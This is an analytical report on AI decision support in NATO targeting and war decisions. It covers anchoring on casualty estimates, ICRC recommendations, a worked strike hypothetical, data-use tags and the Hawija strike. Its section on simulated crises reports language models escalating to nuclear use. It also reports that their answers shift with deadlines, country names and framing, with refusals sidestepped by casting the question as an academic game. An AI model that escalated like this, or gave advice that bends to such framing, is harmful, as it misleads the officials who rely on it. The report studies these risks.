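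The example also supports the other side. Dorsey acknowledges the law professor Geoffrey Corn's explanation that the cut-off was meant to send harder decisions to more senior people, not to settle what was lawful. A cut-off of zero was a strong protection because no commander could accept an expected civilian death without higher approval. The Pentagon had dropped the cut-off from its doctrine by 2018, but NATO still has something similar. The Council authorises a permitted level of civilian harm for each operation, and targets that exceed a commander's share of it go to a higher authority. Even within that level, NATO doctrine requires the commander to decide for each target whether the harm would be excessive. The dispute is over whether commanders really do this.

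The fourth step needs better evidence. Anchoring is well established in general, but Dorsey's two papers report no experiment in which commanders saw a casualty estimate and then misjudged an attack. Her example of lost skill is a medical study which found that doctors became worse at detecting cancer after using AI support. The Israeli experiment in *Black Box Warfare* compared trust in human and machine sources but did not test anchoring on a number.

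The danger is plausible, but the argument does not establish how often it occurs. The danger also depends on when people see the software's numbers. A commander who writes down the harm she expects before opening the software's estimate has less reason to shift her judgement towards it.

### The case that better data protects civilians

Commanders also misjudge attacks because they don't know who is at the target. The ICRC suggests designing systems specifically to protect civilians, for instance by tracking them and alerting forces to their presence, or by recognising the emblems that mark protected people and places. For example, a model that compares a month of pictures might detect that forty people enter a supposedly empty warehouse every morning, while an analyst who saw only the noon picture would miss them. Software could also help staff choose the weapon that would do the least incidental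 harm.

Software can also reveal harm far from the explosion. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026) gives the example of an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. Without a model, a commander knows that destroying the substation would cause a blackout, but not how long it would last or whom it would affect. A model of the power grid could estimate the length of the blackout and show which hospitals and water pumps would lose power, giving the commander more to consider.

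A model's prediction also changes what a commander can legally be expected to foresee. If the model predicts that a town will have no water for ten days, she can't later call that harm unforeseeable. A headquarters that avoids running the model has a poor defence if it should reasonably have obtained the facts.

Geairon warns that the same models can hide harm. Their data often leaves out improvised repairs and the informal routes by which people get food and medicine in a war. The loss of a school, which may also have been a shelter and a meeting place, is hard to quantify and easily underestimated. The commander may then leave serious harm out of her decision without choosing to ignore it.

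The evidence on whether AI protects or harms civilians is thin. Those who expect it to protect them can point to the software's capabilities and to similar models in the energy industry and disaster planning, but Geairon notes that the military uses remain largely undocumented in public. Those who expect harm can point to the war in Gaza, and Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* finds that claims of better legal compliance "sit uneasily" with reports from there. But those reports can't separate the effect of the software from that of the orders its users received, and nobody can observe how the same army would have fought without the software.

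Better evidence would come from comparing the civilian harm staff predicted with the harm that occurred, over many attacks, some with AI and some without. Dorsey recommends comparing predicted and actual harm, measured in the same way before and after an attack. NATO's sixth phase already includes tracking civilian casualties, so a headquarters would have some of the data.

In the meantime, both arguments can guide practice. A headquarters can make much more use of the software to look for civilians and for ways to spare them, which is where the case for better data is strongest. It can do this without using the software to decide how many civilian deaths to accept, which is where Dorsey's warning matters most.

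### Bias and the duty of constant care

Software that identifies civilians may recognise some groups less reliably than others. In *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) describe two ways in which such bias causes harm. A system may misidentify civilians as threats. For example, if its developers assumed that prepaid phone cards indicate an enemy fighter, it could flag migrant workers, who often use them. A system may also fail to detect civilians. If its training data contained few people in wheelchairs, it may miss them when estimating who is near a target.

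An overall accuracy figure can hide this. Suppose 100 people live near the yard, and ten of them use wheelchairs. A detector that finds only five of the wheelchair users but 95 per cent of the others still finds about 90 per cent of everyone.

Bruun and Bo, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argue that reducing such bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice. The duty of constant care protects the whole civilian population, whose members differ in age, sex, ethnicity and disability. A force is not taking constant care to spare them all if it uses a system that overlooks some of them and it knows this or could easily find out.

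This explains persuasively what the duty is for, but it is less clear what the duty requires in a particular case. Bruun and Bo acknowledge that states and experts still have to work this out. They don't expect anyone to remove every bias. Their main remedies are representative data and several layers of human checking. To get representative data, a force has to collect more information about local people, which may mean more surveillance. For the drilling yard, a simpler start would be to ask which people who live and work there are probably missing from the model's training data, such as night watchmen asleep in their cabs.

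### The ICRC's recommendations

The ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations, but that commanders may use software to inform those decisions, and that careful use can reduce risks to civilians. An annex to its submission contains 16 preliminary recommendations on decision support, which aren't binding but are a useful checklist for a headquarters.

Under the design recommendations, developers should build screens that don't overwhelm users, let them challenge an output and show how current the data is. They should include realistic civilians and an enemy who uses deception in their tests, and repeat the tests when the system or its use changes. The ICRC also takes the broader view of legal review, which is that states must review decision-support systems that form part of the process in which a weapon will be used, including how automation bias might affect the users.

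Before using an AI system, a force should ask whether to use one for the task at hand. The ICRC would rule out AI decision support in nuclear command and control, and any system that feeds targets directly to weapons that attack people autonomously. Users must compare the output with all other information reasonably available and must not rely on it alone. In detention operations, the authorities should keep direct contact with detainees. After using a system, a force should review how it performed and how people responded to it. If there are problems, the force should suspend the system until someone has fixed and retested it.

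Headquarters will find "tactical patience" the hardest recommendation to follow. It may mean slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought, but militaries buy these systems largely to go faster, and the ICRC doesn't suggest how long a pause should be. A headquarters could begin by pausing only for attacks near civilians, and keep the faster pace for ships at sea or tanks in open country.

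### A hypothetical attack

Suppose the eleven trucks are back in the yard, and the commander may approve attacks with up to five expected civilian deaths. The software recommends bombing the trucks at 14.00, with an identification score of 94 per cent and an estimate of three civilian deaths. The attack seems permissible on both figures.

The analyst first has to find out what the score means. A score of 94 per cent may measure only how closely the trucks resemble the launchers in the training pictures. She checks earlier results and finds that only six in ten flags with such a high score in this region were right. The picture is also nine hours old. The score is based on the shape of the vehicles, so it can't establish who is using them or for what.

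The casualty estimate is an average, so an estimate of three deaths could mean that three people will almost certainly die. It could also mean a 90 per cent chance that nobody will and a 10 per cent chance that thirty will, perhaps because a bus sometimes stops outside the gate. In that case, finding out when the bus comes could remove nearly all the risk.

The estimate also depends on the identification. The software counted three people outside the fence and assumed that the six men inside were soldiers. If the trucks are drilling rigs, those men are civilians. With a 40 per cent chance of that, and assuming all six would die, the expected number of civilian deaths is

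3 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4,

which is above her limit. The calculation is useful for exposing the hidden assumption, but she shouldn't treat it as the legal test. With a 40 per cent chance that the trucks are civilian, the attack already fails on distinction, and no casualty figure can make up for that.

The software counted only deaths from the explosion. A substation beside the yard powers the water pumps for a town of 20,000 people. If fragments damage it, the town may have no running water for eight days, and people may fall ill from drinking river water. Some of them could die weeks later, and no estimate would include their deaths. Lawyers disagree about how indirect an effect a commander must consider, but she can easily foresee that damage to the substation would stop the pumps.

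She therefore has several choices besides yes and no. A drone could look at the yard in twenty minutes. A smaller weapon might spare the substation. If the trucks leave, she could attack them on an empty road, and where they go would help show what they are. But waiting is risky, because if the trucks are launchers, they might fire first or disappear into a forest.

Now suppose a linguist reports an intercepted order for a unit in the yard to fire on an allied town in ten minutes. That leaves no time for the drone. But the order is also strong evidence, independent of the picture, that the trucks are launchers, and it greatly increases the advantage of destroying them. Attacking without the drone could then be reasonable, though if a smaller weapon is ready and would work, she must still use it.

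The table lists what she should ask, decide and record.

| Subject | Ask | Decide | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | How often are such scores right here, and what other evidence is there? | Whether she is reasonably certain that the trucks are launchers | The evidence, its age and any doubts the analyst raised |
| Further checks | What could a drone or another source add, and how soon? | Whether to wait | Each check that staff skipped, and why it wasn't feasible |
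| People | Whom does the estimate count, whom might it miss, and what is the worst likely case? | Which time and weapon would harm the fewest civilians | The estimate, its range and its assumptions |
| Services | What depends on the substation, and how long would repairs take? | Whether to attack differently or somewhere else | The services likely to fail, and any plan to help |
| Advantage | What would destroying the trucks prevent? | Whether the remaining civilian harm would be excessive | Her reasons, in words |
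| Late changes | Who is watching the yard, and can they still stop the attack? | What would make her cancel | When someone last looked, and what they saw |

This would take too long for every target on a long list, but staff can prepare most of the answers in advance. The commander's own job is to be certain enough about the target, choose the least harmful way to attack it and weigh the remaining harm. NATO already considers it imperative to keep formal records of the decision and the advice behind it, especially in phases 2 and 4.

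A legal adviser who reads a month of these records can often tell whether commanders are still making the judgement themselves. If the reasons repeat the software's summary word for word, they probably aren't. It is also a bad sign if expected deaths cluster just below the limit, because this suggests that staff adjust the estimates until they fit. Another bad sign is that nobody has cancelled an attack after seeing something new.

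## Using AI analysis in political decisions about war

A commander who doubts that eleven trucks are launchers can send a drone to look. Ministers rarely have such a simple check when they have to decide whether an adversary means to attack or who was behind a past attack, partly because intentions can't be observed directly. Ministers also tend to work from a page or two of text that several offices have already shortened, so they are further from the evidence than the commander, although their decision matters more.

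### What the Council has to decide

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the allies treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on them all. Each must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which can include armed force but doesn't have to. The treaty does not define an armed attack. Since 2014 the allies have accepted that a cyberattack could count as one, and they would decide this case by case.

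NATO's members have invoked Article 5 once. On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, the North Atlantic Council agreed that the article would apply if the attacks had been directed from abroad. On 2 October, after American officials had briefed the allies on the evidence, the Secretary General announced that this condition had been met. The allies had to judge both how serious the attacks were and who was behind them, and the second judgement took 20 days longer.

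Software can now help answer both questions well before an ambassador reads anything. One model may match pieces of malicious code, a second may summarise the analysts' report, and a third may translate the summary for a minister. The minister then instructs the ambassador, who may know only that the national intelligence service is "fairly sure" of its conclusion.

### Concerns about AI in decisions to go to war

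Most research on military AI concerns how forces fight. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) considers the earlier decision about whether to fight at all, and describes two ways AI could affect it. Automated defences could start a war by themselves, for example if two countries' underwater drones misread each other. Decision-support systems could also inform the leaders who decide. Erskine and Miller acknowledge that such direct advice is still largely speculative, but AI already contributes indirectly through intelligence analysis.

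AI analysis could complicate decisions about war in four ways. States predict one another's behaviour by assuming that people on the other side will hesitate, feel fear and send signals, and machine advice could make those predictions wrong. Leaders may defer to the software and lose the skill of judging without it. A government may be unable to explain to its citizens or to other states why it went to war. Finally, AI may change political institutions, for instance by making a state less responsive to criticism from abroad.

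Erskine and Miller also doubt that keeping a "human in the loop" is enough, because there may be several loops. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often compete. If each has its own AI system, a president could receive conflicting assessments during a crisis.

They argue partly that language models only imitate reasoning and "always make things up". That claim is hard to defend for current models, but their warning doesn't depend on it. A system that reasons well can still be wrong about what a foreign government wants, and well-written text makes the error harder to notice.

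#### The people who connect the software

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) describes a group that most accounts leave out, the integrators who link the developers of an AI system to the politicians and officers who use it. Integrators help choose what data goes in, fit the system into existing procedures and teach users to interpret the results. Nobody notices their work when it is done well, and people tend to blame failures on the design or the user.

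An integrator who sets a minister's screen to show three options instead of ten influences a decision about war without appearing to make one. This is another example of the problem of many hands, but here the integrators may be temporary contractors whom a powerful user can overrule or dismiss. Müller and colleagues recommend compulsory training, minimum standards for the role and organised discussions between integrators and users.

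They also argue, correctly, that nobody can prove a decision to start a war wrong, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. But the factual claims behind the decision can be checked. A government can see whether troops crossed the border by the predicted date, and inspectors can look for a weapons stockpile. It can therefore measure how often its system is right about such claims, even if it can never score the system's advice to go to war.

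#### The comparison with human staff

Leaders have always relied on other people's work. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy depended on specialists to tell him what aerial photographs of Cuba showed. Officials have always shortened reports, dropped options and decided what a leader would see. Their work could go badly wrong, as British assessments of Iraq's weapons did before the 2003 war. A rule that leaders must understand every step behind the advice they receive would have prevented governments from using intercepted communications, as well as AI analysis.

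Some of the concerns remain after this comparison. Kennedy could ask the specialists how they knew, and a good adviser might tell him that he was asking the wrong question. A leader can also question a language model, but its explanation may not describe what produced the answer. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, whereas advisers in different ministries make different ones. And changing a model's standing instructions is not visible in the way that appointing a new chief of staff is.

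Competing AI assessments are less of a problem than Erskine and Miller suggest. They make a leader's work harder, but they also show that the evidence supports more than one conclusion.

### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but later experiments have followed a similar design.

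In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used a small model from Mistral to repeat part of an earlier experiment and test two simple changes. Lowering the model's temperature from 1 to 0.01, which makes its output less random, cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Adding fewer than 50 words to an 1,800-word prompt, telling the model to write down ways to reduce risk before it acted, cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions.

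Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. Their result is encouraging, but it covers one small model, and they did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. The result also shows how much power an integrator has. If 50 words can make a model's advice much more cautious, a different 50 might make it more aggressive, and a minister would probably not see the words in either case.

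#### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

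| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. This caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars in the last row, so Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war.

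Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so Payne can't attribute the whole difference to time pressure.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Kennedy helped to end the real Cuban missile crisis of 1962 by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Türkiye, a NATO ally. A staff that asked a model for options could easily fail to notice that concessions were missing.

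#### The same question asked five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice instead of running a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the models had to recommend one of a few listed actions. Each model answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order. On the escalation questions, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

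The models often disagreed with themselves:

| Model | Escalation questions with the same answer all five times | Questions with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

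An official who asks once sees one of these answers and cannot know that the next might be different. Lowering the temperature would probably make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged over all models, the nuclear share was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), however, older models were most aggressive when they acted for the United States or Britain. The two tests measured different things, but a government can't assume that a pattern found in one model will hold in the next.

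A model's advice can also depend on how a question is worded and which language the model reasons in. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several of the nine models tested refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine would discuss the same choice as a move in an academic game. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The effect of language is relevant to NATO because it has two official languages and its members' ministers work in many more.

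#### What the simulations reveal about real advice

The rates in these experiments are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games but recommended their use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Unlike a single question, a game has a winner and offers many chances to escalate. The game may also partly explain the missing concessions. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options on arms control, the models did so 14 times and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

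The experiments are better evidence that models' answers are unstable. If a deadline, a country's name or a second attempt changes the answer in a simple test, a government should expect the same in practice until it has checked. *The Prompt War* (2025) describes a cheap way to check by giving a model the same text about a possible intervention many times while varying seven details, such as the expected casualties and the probability of victory. Officials can then see which details affect the advice and judge whether those details should.

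None of these studies measured what leaders do with the advice. Jensen and colleagues, who also had no human answers for comparison, call for research on both points. The most useful experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis with and without a model's help and compare their decisions.

### What senior officers think

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at two American war colleges to rate their trust in hypothetical AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports that surveys of Finnish staff-course students in 2023 and 2025 found strong support for using AI in demanding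 military tasks as long as people stay involved.

These officers do not seem ready to hand over decisions to a machine. But Lushenko collected their answers in October 2023, and the scenarios described army units using a new technology in a war that had already begun, not a decision about whether to start one. An officer who distrusts an imprecise drone might still accept a persuasive two-page summary of an adversary's intentions.

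### Whether strategic judgement must stay human

In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 3 December 2026), the strategy scholar M.L.R. Smith defines strategy as working out how to use the available means for political ends when an opponent is doing the same and much is uncertain. This definition does not require the strategist to be human. Smith distinguishes intelligence, which includes gathering information and reasoning from it, from judgement. As AI makes intelligence easier to obtain, judgement becomes more important. He leaves open whether AI can only support judgement or might one day exercise it.

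One argument for letting AI do more is that human judgement about war has a poor record. Leaders get tired, angry and attached to their plans. Erskine and Miller describe work by Vold, who thinks AI could offset some of these weaknesses and help commanders compare options. If a system gave better advice, insisting on human judgement could lead to more deaths.

On the other side, Erskine and Miller cite Renic, who argues that relying on such systems keeps leaders from developing a "tragic sensibility", an awareness of how little anyone can foresee in war. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) summarises a different argument by the law professor Thomas A. Smith. He assumes that the machine's advice is better, so following it is rational each time. But after a career of following it, people may no longer be able to control the machine. Telling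 them to be braver won't help, because each decision to defer was sound.

His assumption would be very hard to establish for decisions about war. Müller and colleagues point out that there are few past decisions to learn from and that each usually involves a new enemy. If a system proved better than people at predicting troop movements, leaders should take its predictions seriously, but this would not show that it is better at deciding whether a border town is worth a war.

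A political decision about war depends on what a society is willing to suffer and risk, as well as on forecasts, and citizens can remove a government that gets this wrong. Even a perfect forecaster would not have the right to choose for them. Better AI models therefore will not weaken the case for keeping the final judgement human, because that case doesn't depend on people being cleverer than the models.

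Thomas Smith warns in an abstract that institutions often demand reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation. A ministry could also ask for reasons from those who accept it. This would support the willingness to say no, which Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, calls the scarcest resource in a headquarters that uses AI.

### A cyberattack with an 80 per cent attribution

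Suppose malicious software shuts down the power grid of a small ally in January. The power is off for three days and 31 people die, most of them in hospitals and unheated homes. The ally asks the Council to invoke Article 5. A larger ally circulates an AI-assisted assessment that there is an 80 per cent probability that State X was behind the attack. A model has matched the code to tools that State X's military has used before.

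The first thing to find out is what the 80 per cent refers to. It may be the chance that a particular group of hackers wrote the code. If there is then a 70 per cent chance that State X's government ordered that group to attack, the chance that the government was responsible is

0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent.

When AI analysis identifies a likely attacker, the Council also needs to know who else might be responsible. Attackers can imitate one another's code, which could mislead a model that looks for similarities. The software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained imitations of North Korean code, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

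Whether 80 per cent confidence about who was responsible is enough depends on what the allies want to do. They can send generators and engineers without knowing who was responsible. If they expelled the wrong country's diplomats, they could largely repair the mistake, but they could not do so after bombing the wrong country. In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms and required the United States to prove that Iran had attacked first. It found the evidence that Iran had laid one mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The court gave no percentage, but a one-in-five chance of error would be difficult to defend.

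The governments need different things before they can responsibly agree:

| Government | What it needs to see | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked ally | How the finding fits its own computer records | It knows its grid best and will have to defend the accusation in public |
| An ally with a strong cyber service | The code and server records, before it reads the model's conclusion | It can form a judgement of its own |
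| An ally without one | What analysts observed, what the model inferred, who else might have done it, and an analyst to question | It can't check the raw data |
| An ally that would send forces | Evidence that State X's government gave the order, and the legal case for the proposed response | Its parliament will ask why its soldiers are at risk |
| An ally that borders State X | An estimate of how State X would retaliate, and how soon | It may be hit first |

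#### If every ally uses the same model

Consensus can work as a check, because any government that spots a mistake can stop the decision. Suppose the attribution is wrong, and a government that examines the evidence for itself has a 10 per cent chance of noticing. If all 32 did so independently, the chance that at least one would notice is

1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97 per cent.

If all 32 allies put the same evidence through the same model and trust the result, they amount to one examiner and the chance falls to 10 per cent, although their vote would look the same. Few allies have the staff to investigate a cyberattack, but even five independent examinations would give a chance of about 41 per cent, about four times the chance with one.

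Even when the attribution is right, independent checks can produce mistaken objections, and State X would welcome the delay. If each government has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, the chance of at least one mistaken objection is about 48 per cent with 32 governments and about 10 per cent with five. A few good examinations are therefore better than 32 hurried ones, and a government that objects should have to say which piece of evidence it doubts, so that others can check it quickly.

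A shared model could also divide the allies. If each government asked it whether to invoke Article 5, the answers might differ because of the language of the prompt, the country named in it or chance, as they did in the experiments. The allies would then share any mistake about who attacked, but disagree about what to do for reasons unrelated to the evidence. They can avoid much of this by using the model to compare evidence and not asking it how to vote.

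NATO often takes decisions by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a government objects before a deadline, so an ally can agree without having examined the evidence. Before the deadline, the chair could ask which governments have examined the evidence themselves and which have relied on someone else's assessment. If five national papers all give a figure of 80 per cent in similar wording, the chair should ask whether the five intelligence services each did their own analysis.

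The Council could also decide in two steps, as it did in 2001. It could agree within a day that the blackout would count as an armed attack if a state directed it, and send help immediately. The allies with strong cyber services would then have a fixed period to examine the code separately, and at least one of them would do so without using the model.

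## Acting together when allies have different rules

Each ally's national caveats still apply after the Council has agreed on an operation, so a single attack can fall under several countries' rules. Such differences are much older than AI, but software that combines allies' contributions makes each country's rules harder to respect, because it often combines the contributions before anyone has asked whose rules apply to the result.

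### National caveats and the red card

In Afghanistan, some allies restricted where their troops could go and which weapons they could use. Some required their senior officer to get permission from home before joining any new operation. In air defence, one country may let its pilots shoot down an object on radar readings alone, while another wants a pilot to see it first, as Tidey explains in *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?* (2025).

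The air-defence caveats are rules about evidence, and AI makes such rules more important. For the eleven trucks, one government might accept a model's label plus an intercepted call as sufficient evidence, while another might insist that a person has examined the original picture.

Commanders tend to dislike caveats because they slow a response. In October 2025, NATO's Secretary General Mark Rutte complained that they "are holding us back", and most defence ministers wanted fewer of them in northern and eastern Europe. NATO's leaders had discussed the same problem in Riga in 2006 without much result. According to Rafael Loss of the European Council on Foreign Relations, this is because caveats concern citizens killing or dying in NATO's name, and governments hold on to that decision more tightly than to any other.

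In coalition air campaigns, a country can also post an officer at headquarters with the power to refuse targets on its behalf. Soldiers call this officer the red card holder. A refusal keeps that country's aircraft out of the strike, but the commander can offer the target to another ally. If one ally's officer refuses to bomb the drilling yard, a less cautious ally may bomb it an hour later. The red card is therefore a more reliable way to keep a country out of a bad strike than to prevent the strike.

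To refuse on good grounds, the officer also needs the evidence behind the recommendation, her own analyst who can judge it and a lawyer she can telephone. If the platform shows only a label, a score and a casualty estimate, she can only trust them or refuse everything. She should also get the file as soon as the software proposes her country's aircraft, because refusing gets harder once the crews are in the air.

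### Limits attached to the data

A country can restrict the use of its intelligence as well as its aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Lubecke, head of AI for the NATO Maven platform, told AFCEA that if a country supplies a picture marked "not for targeting", his team can add a metadata tag that keeps the picture out of the targeting workflow. Cryptography binds the limits to the data as it moves between NATO systems. Previously, the country had to rely on people not to forward an email.

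This is a real improvement as long as the information stays in the tagged picture. But suppose a language model reads an analyst's note on the picture together with 39 other reports and writes, "Eleven probable launchers are in the yard." That sentence is a new item. If it carries no tag, a targeting officer can read what the picture's owner meant to keep out of targeting, without anyone breaking a rule. Lubecke himself warned that language models used across large collections of data can undermine a country's control over that data unless there is a framework to prevent it.

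The obvious remedy is for every summary to inherit the strictest tag among its sources. But tags then spread quickly. If 5 per cent of reports are marked "not for targeting", the chance that a summary of 40 randomly chosen reports includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

Targeting staff would lose most summaries, and someone would soon give them a way to override the tag. A better approach would be for the model to write a separate targeting summary, drawing only on reports that may be used for targeting. This would take little extra work, although the targeting summary would sometimes omit the best evidence.

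The country that owns a picture needs to rule on two further cases. Staff might use a tagged picture only to decide where to send a drone, and then build the target file from the drone's pictures. Whether that counts as targeting depends on why the owner set the limit. The drone solves the problem if the owner was worried about imprecise coordinates, but not if its parliament has forbidden any part in the attack. The owner should also say whether NATO may train a model on the picture, because the tag won't carry over to what the model learns.

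A tag can also do harm when it works as intended. Suppose the restricted picture shows drilling pipe stacked beside the trucks, which suggests they are civilian. The tag hides the picture from the people deciding whether to bomb the trucks, and the crew dies because of a limit that someone may have meant as a safeguard. So the restriction should read "not for use in support of an attack", with an exception for anything that suggests a target is civilian. An ally that can't release the picture could still send a warning to hold fire.

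During an exercise, a headquarters can test its tags by planting a restricted picture with an invented detail, such as a truck with an unusual number painted on its roof. If the number appears in a target file a week later, the limit on the picture's use has failed at some point.

### The Hawija strike of 2015

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija where Islamic State (IS) made car bombs. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding area. The strike killed at least 70 civilians, according to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a letter to parliament. The Dutch peace organisation PAX counts at least 85.

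AI was not at issue in Hawija, but the Dutch acted on an ally's analysis that they could not adequately review. A country that receives a target from a shared AI system it can't inspect is in the same position.

The United States led the coalition against IS and, with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, selected and developed targets, then passed them to other countries to attack. An independent committee under Winnie Sorgdrager reported on the Hawija strike in January 2025. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* summarises its findings about the Dutch role. The Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target and no means of verifying the American information, and no Dutch military lawyer was present to advise the red card holder. The armed forces had anticipated the problem and written doctrine about it in late 2014, but changed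 nothing in practice.

The committee also found that the Dutch could and should have known that people lived around the factory, many of them displaced by the war. The Dutch did not know enough about how much explosive the factory held. According to PAX's *Committee Sorgdrager*, the committee concluded that the Netherlands took a major risk.

It is uncertain whether better Dutch staffing would have prevented the deaths. An analyst given a map and a week might well have noticed the displaced families, but the quantity of explosives may have been impossible for anyone to determine. Still, a red card holder who knew that nobody could estimate the size of the explosion would have had a strong reason to refuse, or to ask for a different time or weapon.

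#### Ten years of explanations

The ministry kept its role secret until journalists exposed it in 2019. The officer commanding the Dutch detachment had telephoned the ministry within hours to report that civilians might have died. But he ticked "no" on the form that asked about suspected civilian harm, because he had no hard evidence. The Sorgdrager committee held that he should have reported the suspicion. Three outside investigators later cleared him. They found that all of the more than 500 Dutch forms from that period followed the same practice of reporting only established facts, and that just one recorded a suspicion. Both conclusions can be right, because the officer could have followed the usual practice even if that practice was wrong.

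In March 2025, two months after the report, the ministry found video from the morning after the strike. It had told the committee that this video no longer existed. A separate inquiry found no sign that anyone had hidden it deliberately. The Sorgdrager committee reopened its work and concluded in January 2026 that the ministry had impermissibly obstructed parliament's oversight. On 9 June 2015, officials had shown the minister a compilation that included parts of the footage. The committee judged that it must have been clear to those present that civilians had almost certainly died.

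The government apologised in March 2025. On 15 January 2026, Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans delivered the apology in person in Hawija, where he listened to survivors and relatives at a meeting of about 100 residents. The government still considers the strike lawful. It has spent nearly 4.5 million euros on two projects for the community and promised another 10 million, according to speakers in the Tweede Kamer's *Addendum op het rapport van de Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija*, the record of a June 2026 parliamentary debate. At that debate his successor, Dilan Yeşilgöz, again refused to pay individual victims. Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026) reports her reasoning that payments could set a precedent and would be hard to make without being arbitrary. Opposition members replied that an Iraqi compensation office and a local organisation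 hold files on the victims, and that the ministry had never asked for them.

#### The court case

Eleven Iraqis, including the mayor of Hawija, are suing the Dutch state, and several of them testified in The Hague in October 2023 (DutchNews, 2023). The state argued that a careful study of people's movements had preceded the strike and that the official estimate predicted only damage to a neighbouring building. PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case* reports that the state also said it could not show the court the target file because most of the material was classified American information.

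On 17 January 2024 the court ordered the state to support its claims with more information, and left other judges to decide what the state may withhold. There is still no final judgment. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands* lists the case as ongoing with no date for the next hearing, and in June 2026 members of parliament still described the question of liability as pending.

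In an earlier Dutch case, a court ruled in 2022 that the state had unlawfully bombed a residential compound in Afghanistan's Chora valley in 2007. The state maintained that the Taliban had been using the compound to attack NATO forces, but could not substantiate this. Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims* reports that the state accepted the judgment and agreed to pay damages. The case suggests that a country that attacks on an ally's evidence may be unable to defend even a lawful decision. If an AI system recommended the attack, the missing evidence could include the model version and its error rates, which a supplier may treat as trade secrets.

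#### The new approval rules

The ministry has committed to new target-approval procedures that bring legal and intelligence expertise into every strike. It will also tell parliament at the start of a mission how good its own intelligence is. Before joining a coalition, it wants letters of intent from its usual partners on matters such as reporting civilian casualties.

A second strike shows why an expert in the headquarters also needs access to details. In March 2016 a Dutch aircraft bombed a university building in Mosul and killed seven civilians from two families who were moving out. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* explains that the American intelligence about IS members living there was seven weeks old, within the coalition's limit. Anyone who checked only for compliance with the rules would have approved the target. The Dutch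 investigators recommended assessing the age of the intelligence for each mission.

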